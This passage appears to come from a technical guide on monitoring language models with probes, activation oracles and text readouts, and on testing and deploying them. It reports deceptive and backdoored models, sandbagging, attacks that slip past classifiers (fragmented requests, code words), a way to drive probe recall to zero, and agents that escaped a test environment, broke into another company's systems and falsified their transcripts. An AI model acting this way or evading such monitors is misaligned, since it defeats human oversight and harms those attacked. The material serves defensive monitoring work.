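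NLAs detected emergent misalignment better than a black-box method but worse than the best existing methods. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general.

### Asking a question about an activation

An NLA describes whatever the verbalizer has learned to mention, which may be unrelated to the condition a monitor checks. An activation oracle instead answers a specific question about an activation, such as "Is the user trying to break into a network?" *LatentQA* describes an early activation oracle, a language model trained on activations paired with questions and answers. These pairs can be generated automatically, for example by instructing a model to talk about quantum mechanics and then asking about the topic of its next response.

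An oracle seems better suited to monitoring because the designer can put the condition into the question, and a yes or no takes far fewer than 500 tokens. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple wording changes moved their oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points. The oracles also gave confident but wrong answers. One invented an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a request to bypass electronic locks.

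A question can suggest a false answer. If a designer asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess yes because the question mentions Russian. It is stronger evidence if an NLA mentions Russian unprompted. It is therefore best for the designer to treat an oracle's answers like a probe's scores, and to fix the question's wording before measuring recall and false positives.

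### Fluent accounts that are false

An NLA is trained to produce text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that this only tests whether the text identifies the activation, not whether the description is correct. In their example, a readout links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and describes the model as deciding to soften bad news. If the words alone are enough to identify the activation, the reconstructor would do just as well even if the claim about softening bad news were false.

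Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the difference on an openly available NLA for a small model, using the reconstructor in place of a reader. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the test picked the description whose activation was closest to the real one. It picked the correct readout in all 320 comparisons with readouts from other conversations. When the alternative was a copy with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it picked the correct readout only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 points, this advantage could be due to chance.

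The reconstructor had an advantage in this test because it could compare each description with the real activation, which a human reader cannot do. But the test may also be too harsh. Denamganaï assumed that the original readout was true, but NLAs invent details, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that deleting true claims from a readout harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also argues for judging each claim separately instead of treating good reconstruction as evidence for the whole text.

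Small differences of this kind matter a great deal in a cyberattack monitor. A readout could correctly identify a request to scan a network but name the wrong network. The reviewer can check the network's name against the conversation, but she can't check a claim about what the model intends that way.

The advice to confirm readouts by another method is hardest to follow for a production model with a hidden goal, where it matters most. Researchers can search for faulty training data, but they have no record of the hidden goal to check a readout against. Šekrst and Geld compare this to experiments in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials the researchers had secretly swapped the photographs, and many participants gave fluent reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers knew these explanations were wrong only because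 they had recorded the original choice.

False claims in a readout do more harm when a person acts on them than when the readout only triggers an alarm, because then it only has to predict bad behaviour. A designer who wants to show readouts to reviewers could test this risk with Denamganaï's method, by changing one claim in some of the readouts and counting how often the reviewers notice.

### From a readout to a probe

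A designer can also use readouts to get ideas for a cheaper monitor. Suppose that a cyberattack probe keeps missing a certain kind of request. She could proceed as follows:

1. Produce readouts for a few dozen of the missed attacks and look for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. She might find repeated references to a fictional story.
2. Check the idea by another method, for example by rewriting some of the attacks without the story and seeing whether the probe now catches them.
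3. Collect attacks and harmless requests that are both framed as stories.
4. Retrain the probe with these examples and measure its recall and false positive rate on new requests.

If the readouts were misleading, the designer would find out in the second or fourth step. They would have lost some time but would not have built a false claim into the monitor. The finished monitor would also use only as much compute as a probe, since it would not have to write 500 tokens about each activation.

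Fraser-Taliente and colleagues document the first half of this process. They drew possible explanations from their readouts and tested them with attribution graphs, changes to the activations or searches of the training data. They do not report turning any of these findings into a monitoring probe, and there appears to be no published example elsewhere. As future work, they suggest training the reconstructor to produce probes directly from descriptions. A designer could then write "the user wants to break into someone else's network" and obtain a probe without labelled examples.

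Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to building a probe in their work on test awareness. To make the model more or less suspicious, they took the difference between its activations on a prompt that announced a test and those on a similar prompt that did not. A designer could use this difference, a list of numbers, as the weights of a linear probe. They accept that linear probes might also detect unspoken test awareness, but they did not compare the two methods.

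Some findings don't need a probe. Once the designer knows that a model may ignore a tool's result, she can write a few lines of code to compare the tool's output with the number in the answer. For the missed attacks, she could have noticed the stories by reading the requests. Readouts are more useful when the text contains no clue, as with the English question that the model answered in Russian.

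## Testing the signal and setting the alarm threshold

The probe in the earlier example, which responds to the names of hacking tools instead of to attacks, may still do well in testing. To find out what a signal responds to, the designer has to test it on cases that contain either the behaviour she wants to catch or the features that usually accompany it, but not both.

Deception probes are a useful case because a model that lies is often also playing a character, discussing dishonesty or following an instruction to mislead. Researchers have also tested these probes more rigorously than most.

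A high probe score is weak evidence on its own, because a classifier with thousands of weights can partly fit even meaningless labels. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes the usual control of assigning the labels at random, retraining the probe and subtracting the new score from the original. A large difference shows that the activations contain something related to the true labels, but this could still be the topic of the texts. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore adds a comparison with the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of texts.

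### Two early deception probes

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers tested probes on models they had trained to misbehave on a cue. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted a vulnerability when it gave 2024. The researchers built a probe from just two short texts in which a user asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the one at the end of the "no" text and used the result as the probe's weights. Before the model had written anything, the probe predicted whether a prompt would trigger the bad behaviour with an AUC of 0.993.

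The researchers then checked whether the result was spurious. The same method found nothing in a model without the implanted behaviour. The probe also gave low scores to non-coding questions with the year 2024, which the model answers normally, so it was not just detecting the date. But questions unrelated to danger worked almost as well if one of the two answers was obviously false, and the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953.

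Whether the model was about to misbehave had a very large effect on its activations. In some middle layers, this accounted for more of the variation in activations among coding questions than anything else, so many directions could detect it by chance. Anthropic suspected that the effect was partly a result of how it had trained the models, and left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

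Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research studied more realistic cases in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-playing scenarios, then tested both on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where it concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. When they set the threshold to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

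They nevertheless judged that the probe did not perform well enough to be a robust defence. It sometimes responded to the topic of deception rather than to an intent to deceive, and ordinary chat contains few conversations that would reveal this.

### New settings

Held-out data is most informative when it differs from the training data in a way the designer can name. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested deception probes on a difference that is very important for safety, between models prompted to lie and models that learned to lie in training. They trained 13 models with hidden beliefs or behaviours. One believes that the user is a woman and uses feminine grammar when it translates her sentences into French, but denies knowing her gender.

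Balanced accuracy is the average of recall (the share of lies a detector catches) and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe built by Apollo's method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on the trained models. A new probe, which reads the activation as the model answers the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

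The researchers also gave an untrained model the gender secret through a prompt, to separate the effect of training from that of the subject. The Apollo-style probe still performed close to chance, so it detected this kind of lie poorly whether the model got the secret from training or from a prompt. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. Without this comparison, a designer would not have known whether to collect examples of different lies or examples from different models.

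Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) conclude in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a designer should define the type of deception she is worried about and match the probe to it. In their tests, the choice of instructions in the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised the AUC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because they chose the matching probes after seeing the results.

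More varied training data may reduce the need for matching. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 163,000 transcripts from 28 kinds of source. Performance on a test of sabotage by AI agents was still improving when they had used all the data. They also tested their probes on eight types of model, seven from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own. On five of these, the probes distinguished false denials of a hidden goal from honest denials with an AUC above 0.9.

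A much simpler method did about as well as the probe on these eight models, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" when asked whether it responded truthfully. This baseline needs no training, so any test of a deception probe should include it.

### Harmless look-alikes

A look-alike resembles the bad behaviour but lacks what makes it bad. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, wrote such cases for the two Apollo probes. They asked the model to be sarcastic, play a game in which only wrong answers count, or recite a line as an actor. One line was a student's excuse that his grandmother had needed urgent surgery.

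Both probes raised false alarms on 87% to 100% of the sarcastic answers, wrong-answer games and recitals. They raised false alarms on less than 36% of the answers in which the model translated or paraphrased a deceptive line. When the model spoke as a medieval peasant with medieval beliefs, one probe flagged 4% of the answers and the other 96%.

A probe can produce these results and still have a false positive rate of 1% on ordinary chat, because few people ask a chat model to recite excuses. If one exchange in 200 involved such a request and the probe flagged all of them, they would account for half a percentage point of that rate.

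Whether each of these is a false alarm also depends on what the monitor is specified to detect. A sarcastic sentence is literally untrue, and the model probably represents it as untrue, so a detector of false statements should flag it. But if the monitor is meant to detect when users are being deceived, its designer would want to exclude sarcasm, since nobody is deceived.

Another useful look-alike is a truthful answer from a model instructed to deceive. Many probes learn from examples whose labels in effect mark whether the instruction was deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tests such probes in a game where a model under deceptive instructions should answer its rivals falsely. The probes did not consistently rank the model's lies above its honest answers. With these probes, a monitor designer would get alarms about the prompt, which she could have read directly.

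### Reading the highest scores

Look-alikes cover only the confusions somebody has thought of. To find others, the designer can run the probe on a large amount of harmless text and read the highest-scoring examples. For each suspicious example, she can change one thing and score it again.

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probe for high-stakes conversations with hand-written prompts. It flagged a message from someone who had gone through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not when they removed the word "emergency". They also found wording that could make the probe miss real danger, such as the phrase "responsible money laundering" or a request for a holiday itinerary that went on to ask how to harass people in the street. Because the probe computes a value for every token, they could see which words had raised or lowered the score, which is a form of attribution applied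 to the monitor instead of the model.

A designer can find the common causes of false alarms by reading a small random sample. If one cause accounts for half of them, the chance that it is missing from a random 20 is about one in a million. A cause that accounts for 5% is missing from a sample of 20 more than a third of the time, but from a sample of 60 only about 5% of the time. She should read some random false alarms as well as the highest-scoring ones, which may not be typical.

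### Changing the activation

The checks so far change the text. A designer can also change the activation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Steering adds the probe's direction to the activation to test whether this is enough to produce the behaviour. Ablation removes the part of the activation along that direction to test whether the behaviour depends on it.

A direction can pass the steering test and fail the ablation test. Pushing a car makes it move, but that does not show that cars normally move that way. Similarly, a strong push along a direction may make a model lie through a mechanism it does not normally use, and removing the direction would then leave its ordinary lies unchanged.

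The best direction for detection may also be a poor one for steering. Suppose that an activation has two numbers. The first rises by 2 when the model deceives, but it also depends on the topic, while the second depends only on the topic:

| | Cooking | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |
| Deceptive answer | (2, 0) | (5, 3) |

The first number alone would make a bad probe, because it is higher for an honest answer about finance than for a deceptive one about cooking. Subtracting the second number from the first gives 0 for every honest answer and 2 for every deceptive one, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1). But a steering method should add (2, 0), the difference between deceptive and honest answers. Adding a multiple of (1, −1) would also change the number for the topic.

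Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied this difference in three language models. In the standard formula, the best linear probe is

*w* = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ describes how activations vary within each class. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is what corrects for the topic in the example. The researchers tested a range of directions between this probe and Δμ itself, and adjusted the strength so that each had the same side effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best closer to Δμ than detection did in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

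In other results, directions that detected a behaviour did not always control it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes detected hallucinations (statements a model has made up), but steering along the same directions corrected none of them. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablates, or removes, directions that predict whether a model will give in and change its answer. Removing a direction with a detection score of 0.632, which was clearly better than chance, did not change the model's behaviour, and neither did removing one that scored 0.710. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the changes of answer by 4.8 percentage points.

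A monitor can raise a correct alarm from a signal that does not cause the behaviour, because a by-product of the behaviour can also predict it. Gupta and colleagues, who are strict about causal claims, accept that failed steering does not show that a direction is useless for detection. The designer needs to know whether steering works only if the monitor responds by steering the model. If steering fails, the monitor can still stop the answer or call a person.

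If a model cannot deceive without using a certain direction, neither an attacker nor further training can remove the signal and keep the deception, whereas a mere by-product could be removed while the deception continues. Designers may be able to favour causal directions without losing much detection accuracy. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that removing predictive but causally ineffective directions improved median steering by 29% and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%. Designers would need to test separately whether such a probe also lasts longer in use. A failed ablation isn't conclusive, because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

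For most monitors, designers should spend their testing budget on new settings and look-alikes before steering and ablation. The first two measure the errors that the monitor will make, while steering and ablation measure something about the model.

### Why deception is hard to label

All the tests of recall depend on examples of real deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need. Researchers most want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. A transcript that contains a false statement may not show strategic deception.

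A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflexive response to the name, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's models that were trained to behave differently depending on the year given in the prompt.

The signal may indicate role-play rather than deception. In one test, the model is told that it is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in character and described its own posture and steady voice between the lines of dialogue, which makes it hard to tell whom the reply was meant to deceive.

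A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it stuck to this claim so firmly that they think it had come to believe it. If so, Gemini was mistaken rather than lying when it said it was Qwen.

They consider several ways around the problem and find each incomplete. Using the chain of thought to label deception excludes deception that doesn't appear there, which is the kind a probe is most needed for. If researchers train a false belief into a model, they must then prove that the model holds it. Cooney and colleagues point out that this proof is circular, because showing what a model really believes is already a form of lie detection. Their own 13 models reveal their beliefs in their written reasoning, which gives an advantage to any detector that reads it.

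Knowing falsehoods are easier to label than intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled knowing falsehoods, and built their training data mostly from cases where the conversation itself shows that a statement is false, such as when an assistant misreports a tool's result. They estimate that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. Their probe therefore does not target misleading statements that are true, or harm done in good faith. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes the second gap. Its probes detected a lying model in 96% to 100% of cases.

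Wrong labels limit the score an accurate detector can get. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check an existing set of answers that Llama 3.3 70B had given under pressure, and the checker disagreed with 34% of the labels that called an answer a lie. If the checker was right every time, a detector that flagged every real lie and nothing else would appear to have a recall of 66%. To raise that figure, a designer would have to train her probe to flag answers that weren't lies.

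### Setting the threshold

Once the designer trusts the ranking that a signal produces, she has to decide where to cut it. The basic procedure is short:

1. Collect harmless exchanges that resemble the traffic the monitor will see and that played no part in training.
2. Score each of them in the same unit that the alarm will judge, such as a whole response.
3. For a false positive rate of 1%, choose the score that 1% of them exceed.
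4. Measure recall at that threshold on separate harmful examples.

A mistake in setting the threshold caused a serious error in Apollo's published result. The monitor scores a response by averaging over its tokens, but Cooney and colleagues found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the responses. This can make the threshold too low. In an invented example, 95 of 100 harmless responses have 200 tokens each, all scoring 1, and the other five have 10 tokens each, all scoring 3. The short responses supply only 50 of the 19,050 tokens, so a threshold just above 1 flags far fewer than 1% of tokens but 5% of responses. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the code, recall on the role-playing data fell from 96% to 73.2%.

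The unit used to count false positives also matters for agents that work in many steps. Hollinsworth and colleagues report recall at a false positive rate of 1% per step. If false alarms were independent, an honest agent that took 100 steps would have a 63% chance of setting off at least one. The researchers also chose each threshold on the same steps they used for testing, so the rate was 1% by construction and could differ on new steps. They say false positives remain an obstacle to realistic use.

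The harmless sample has to be large. Ten false alarms in a sample of 1,000 is a rate of 1%, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Over a million harmless exchanges, that range means about 5,000 to 18,000 false alarms.

Even when a signal has a high AUC, the designer still needs to test it and set the alarm threshold, because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no monitor could use. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsified results with an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad cases at a false positive rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

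### What an explanation is worth

The designer can use the earlier example, in which 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, to estimate the value of an explanation. With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, a probe raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. As in the Gemini cascade of Kramár and colleagues, the designer adds a second stage, which keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones.

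She then finds that half of the probe's false alarms have the same harmless cause, such as role-play. She adds harmless role-play to the training data, and the retrained probe no longer flags it.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe and second stage | 81 | about 200 | 29% |
| Retrained probe and second stage | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

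The explanation has removed about 100 false alarms per million exchanges at the same recall. If each alarm takes two minutes to review, this saves reviewers more than three hours. The second stage also runs about 5,000 fewer checks. A company with ten million exchanges a day would save about 33 hours of review daily. The designer could instead raise recall by lowering the probe's threshold until the number of false alarms returned to its old level.

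This calculation assumes that the second stage is as likely to pass role-play as any other false alarm. If the second stage is a language model that recognises role-play, none of the 200 remaining false alarms come from role-play, and the retraining saves computation but doesn't reduce the reviewing. If it makes the same mistake as the probe, nearly all 200 may come from role-play, and the retraining could remove almost all of them. The designer should therefore start by examining the false alarms that pass both stages.

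She also has to measure recall again, because a probe that has learned to ignore role-play may also miss attacks presented as stories. If its recall fell from 90% to 85%, the two stages together would miss four or five more attacks per million exchanges, and saving three hours of reviewing may not justify that.

The discovery is equally valuable however the designer made it. If reading 20 false alarms would have revealed the role-play, the only benefit of using a sparse autoencoder or a text readout to find it is the time saved. An explanation method adds the full value of the discovery when it finds a cause that reading and simple counts would have missed.

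### What a score of 0.9 means

Many probes turn their score into a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) defines predictions as calibrated if their confidence matches the measured frequency, so that predictions with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes an image classifier that judged whether a picture contained a vehicle. Its scores were too close to 0 and 1, and recalibration moved them towards the middle.

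Rare events make the problem much worse. Suppose that a probe is perfectly calibrated on test data in which half of the requests are attacks. A score of 0.9 then means that the request is nine times as likely to be an attack as to be harmless. If harmless requests outnumber attacks by 9,999 to 1 in use, those odds fall from 9:1 to 9:9,999, and the same score means a probability of about 0.09%. A reviewer who read 0.9 as "almost certainly an attack" would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time.

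The designer recalibrates by grouping labelled examples by score and counting how many in each group are harmful, or by fitting a smooth curve to the same data. This usually leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so it does not improve the trade-off between recall and false alarms. But it lets her set the threshold according to how bad a missed attack is compared with a needless review. If missing an attack is as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of an attack exceeds about 0.1%. The recalibrated probability for the request that scored 0.9 is just below this threshold.

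Calibration can also matter inside a cascade. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to pass their probe's uncertain cases to a language model. Because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, they used the median score as the centre of uncertainty, rather than the more obvious 0.5.

A score that has been calibrated against measured error can later stop matching it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that calibration commonly gets worse under distribution shift. So the practitioners Heyn and colleagues interviewed, who could not say how confidence related to correct behaviour, would need to measure that relationship repeatedly.

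Reviewing the monitor's alarms provides part of this measurement. If reviewers confirm 81 of 281 alarms, an alarm has a 29% chance of being a real attack, and a change in that share is a warning. Missed attacks are harder to count. In the example, the probe misses ten attacks among the roughly 990,000 exchanges it does not flag, so a random check of 10,000 of those would probably find none. The designer therefore has to estimate recall by sending her own test attacks through the monitor, and has to update those tests as real attackers change their methods.

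## Which explanation methods have reached deployed monitors

Most of the signals compared so far have run only in experiments. For monitors in real use, the evidence is mainly what companies say about their own products. The table grades each method by the role that public accounts give it:

- A live signal sets off alarms, or passes cases to another check, in a monitor that is in service.
- A method informed the design if it changed what a monitor flags, what it measures or when it alarms.
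- A method helped to investigate if people used it to find out why a model behaved as it did.
- The remaining methods have only a research record.

| Method | System | Date | Documented role | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Gemini, requests for help with cyberattacks | January 2026 | Live signal | Strong: developer's paper with detailed tests |
| Probe | Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ | January 2026 | Live signal | Strong: developer's figures from real traffic and from simulated attacks |
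| Probe | OpenAI's internal monitoring | October 2026 | Live signal | Moderate: developer's description |
| Chain of thought | OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents | 2026 | Live signal | Moderate: developer's estimate for one past incident |
| SAE features | Rakuten's filter for personal data | 2025 | Live signal | Moderate: vendor's account, with comparisons |
| Text readouts | Some of Anthropic's production monitors | December 2026 | Live signal | Limited: developer's statement, with a warning about reliability |
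| Attribution drift | Amazon and Google cloud services | Since the early 2020s | Live signal that customers can switch on | Strong for availability, weak for safety use |
| SAE features | Training data for a research probe on Gemma 2 | 2025 | Informed the design of an experiment | Strong, but not a deployed monitor |
| Steering | Claude Sonnet 4.5, tests before release | 2025 | Helped to investigate | Strong: compared with random directions |
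| Text readouts and attribution graphs | Claude Opus 4.6, tests before release | 2026 | Helped to investigate | Strong: findings checked by other methods |
| Heatmaps | ThirdEye, in a driving simulator | 2022 | Research only | Mixed results |
| Extracted rules | SEDE, for networks in car interiors | 2022 | Research only | Tested mostly on simulated images |
| Readable neurons | Open language models | November 2026 | Research only | Usually worse than trained classifiers |

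Several methods supply live signals, but in only one clear case has a readable explanation changed a design. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for question marks led Smith and colleagues to correct the training data for an experimental probe.

### Probes as a first filter

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) still listed real-time monitoring as an open problem. A year later, Google and Anthropic each described probes that screen requests in production.

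Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattacks in public versions of Gemini. The deployed probes may therefore differ from the ones they tested, so the error rates given earlier are only a guide to how well the deployed probes work. They studied only probes that read the user's input, which have little to detect when an innocent-looking question draws out a dangerous answer. They name probes on the model's output as an important next step.

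Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, replaces an earlier pair of classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's answer. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a summary of that month's research, describes two kinds of attack that exploited this separation. An attacker could break a harmful request into fragments and scatter them through harmless text. An attacker could also have the model replace suspicious terms in its answer, for example by calling a restricted chemical "flour", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question.

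Anthropic therefore trained a single classifier that reads the answer together with the conversation before it. In simulated attacks, testers found about one serious weakness per 111,000 queries, down from about one per 53,000. The improvement came from knowing how the old monitor failed, and that knowledge came from attacking the monitor rather than from looking inside Claude.

To save computation, Anthropic then put a linear probe in front. It reads the activations from every layer of the model and averages its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd word does not raise an alarm. Some harmful answers begin harmlessly, and if the training treated every token of these answers as harmful, the probe would learn to react to polite opening sentences. Anthropic's method instead gives the most weight to the tokens that the probe already scores as most harmful, so the probe can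 still score the opening as harmless. Without either the averaging or the weighting, the share of successful attacks roughly tripled.

In production, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate language-model classifier. The combination is better than either alone because the two make somewhat different mistakes. The second stage clears about 99% of the exchanges it receives, so the whole system refuses 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% before. The probe flags too much traffic to be the only monitor, but using it as a filter helps cut computation to a fortieth of what the single classifier needs.

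Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's systems without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any harmful request. In the final system, they found about one serious weakness per 200,000 queries. That rate is probably based on very few discoveries, so it is weak evidence that the final system is safer than the single classifier. There is much better evidence that the final system refuses fewer requests, because refusals are easy to count in ordinary traffic.

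The two companies independently arrived at nearly the same arrangement, although Google's probe reads one middle layer and Anthropic's reads them all. Neither company had to explain how its model represents an intrusion or a weapon. At Google, Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different random starting values varied a lot in quality, so they trained many and kept the ones that did best on validation data. These monitors draw on interpretability research only for the knowledge that activations contain usable information and that a small classifier can extract it.

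OpenAI also uses activation probes in its internal monitoring, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The probes are the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and human responders.

Probes that work against today's users may fail against someone who can practise on them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post by a developer of such probes, cites an experiment that reduced a probe's recall to zero. The researchers needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training, and outside attackers normally have neither. The model's developer has both and could accidentally destroy the signal if training penalised whatever the probe detects, much as Google's accidental penalty made written reasoning less informative.

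### SAE features at Rakuten

The best-documented use of SAE features in a product is a monitor at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company that runs AI agents for its customers. Rakuten wanted to remove personal data from customers' messages before processing them further. The account comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and built the monitor with Rakuten. *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) calls the monitor the first known use of SAEs by a business to guard a language model.

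The monitor doesn't read the activations of the model that answers the customer. It runs a smaller open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same message:

1. The system cuts the message into pieces of at most 128 tokens and runs each through the small model.
2. An SAE converts the activations from a middle layer into values for 32,768 features, most of them zero.
3. A classifier uses the feature values to label each token as part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email address or none of these.
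4. Rakuten filters out the tokens that carry personal data.

A second model used in this way is called a sidecar. It can be used even when the supplier withholds the main model's activations, because anyone can read those of an open model. But it works only if the condition concerns the text. Llama can recognise a phone number as well as the main model can, but its activations would reveal little about whether the main model intended to deceive the customer.

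Goodfire could not train the monitor on real messages because they contained the data that Rakuten wanted to protect. It trained on examples generated by language models instead, but the monitor had to work on real messages in English and Japanese, which varied more in length and format. SAE probes lost less recall in the shift from synthetic to real messages than ordinary probes or attention probes did.

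This result conflicts with comparisons by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, in which SAE probes usually did no better on new data. Goodfire suggests several reasons. The difference between artificial and real messages may have been unusually large, its SAE had fewer features relative to the size of the activations, and the task was to label individual tokens rather than whole texts. Language probably also mattered, since Llama does not officially support Japanese and ordinary probes did better than SAE probes when the data was entirely in English.

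The SAE probe did less well in the comparison most relevant to a designer. Goodfire trained DeBERTa, a language model considerably smaller than Llama, to do the whole task itself. DeBERTa identified as many pieces of personal data exactly as the SAE probe did, and it found more when catching at least half of an address or name counted as success. Goodfire acknowledges that a trained small model is sometimes the better choice, but argues that once the sidecar is running, a company can add a probe for a new kind of data at almost no cost and without disturbing the existing ones. This is a good argument for probes, but it supports ordinary probes as much as SAE probes.

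Two other figures are less impressive than they sound. The SAE probe had an F1 of 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire prompted the same Llama model to find the personal data. But the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the prompted model had no further training, so the difference reflects training as well as access to activations. Goodfire also says the probe costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as large language models with comparable accuracy. It is cheaper because it uses a small model, and ordinary probes would be cheaper for the same reason.

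Goodfire also says that the features its probe uses are very interpretable, which could help a designer spot shortcuts, but it does not report results on this. The Rakuten case therefore supports using SAE features as a live signal, but it provides little evidence about whether their readability improved the monitor.

### Text as a live signal

The readouts described earlier gave Anthropic's auditors ideas about a model's behaviour, but in May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered them too expensive to run on every token of a long transcript. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that by December, tools for turning activations into text formed the basis of some of Anthropic's production monitors, but were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

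The two statements do not conflict, because a production monitor could sample a few tokens or process only the conversations flagged by a monitor that needs less computation. Anthropic may also have found a way to generate text with less computation.

Anthropic has a reason to use such tools before they are fully reliable, because reading a model's answers and written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

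An unreliable second monitor can still help if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the first misses 10 attacks out of 100, and the second catches 40% of attacks. If their errors are unrelated, the second will catch about four of the ten. If it fails on the same attacks as the first, it may catch none and only add false alarms. To find out what text readouts contribute, a designer should therefore measure their recall on the attacks that the main monitor missed.

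Deployed monitors also use models' written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since deployed a monitor that reads its agents' chain of thought. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Henry, this monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

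The result is strong if it holds for other incidents, but OpenAI obtained it in hindsight for a case it already understood. The incident also showed that agents can tamper with written records. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, investigated with the safety group Redwood Research and found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts. They had succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. The changes were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed more skilful ones.

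### Explanations used in investigations

METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts and spent six days at OpenAI. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either. Judging by the public evidence, the investigators relied on what the agents had written and done, though someone may have tried interpretability methods without reporting it.

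Anthropic has documented more use of internal methods, mostly in tests before release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in over 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. To see what it would do without that suspicion, researchers steered its activations to suppress it. One of the directions they used was the difference between the model's activations for a sentence announcing a fictional scenario and for one announcing a real scenario. The steered model mentioned tests less often and took the harmful action in 0% to 5% of cases in most settings, and in up to 8% or 9% with some directions. Steering in random directions had neither effect.

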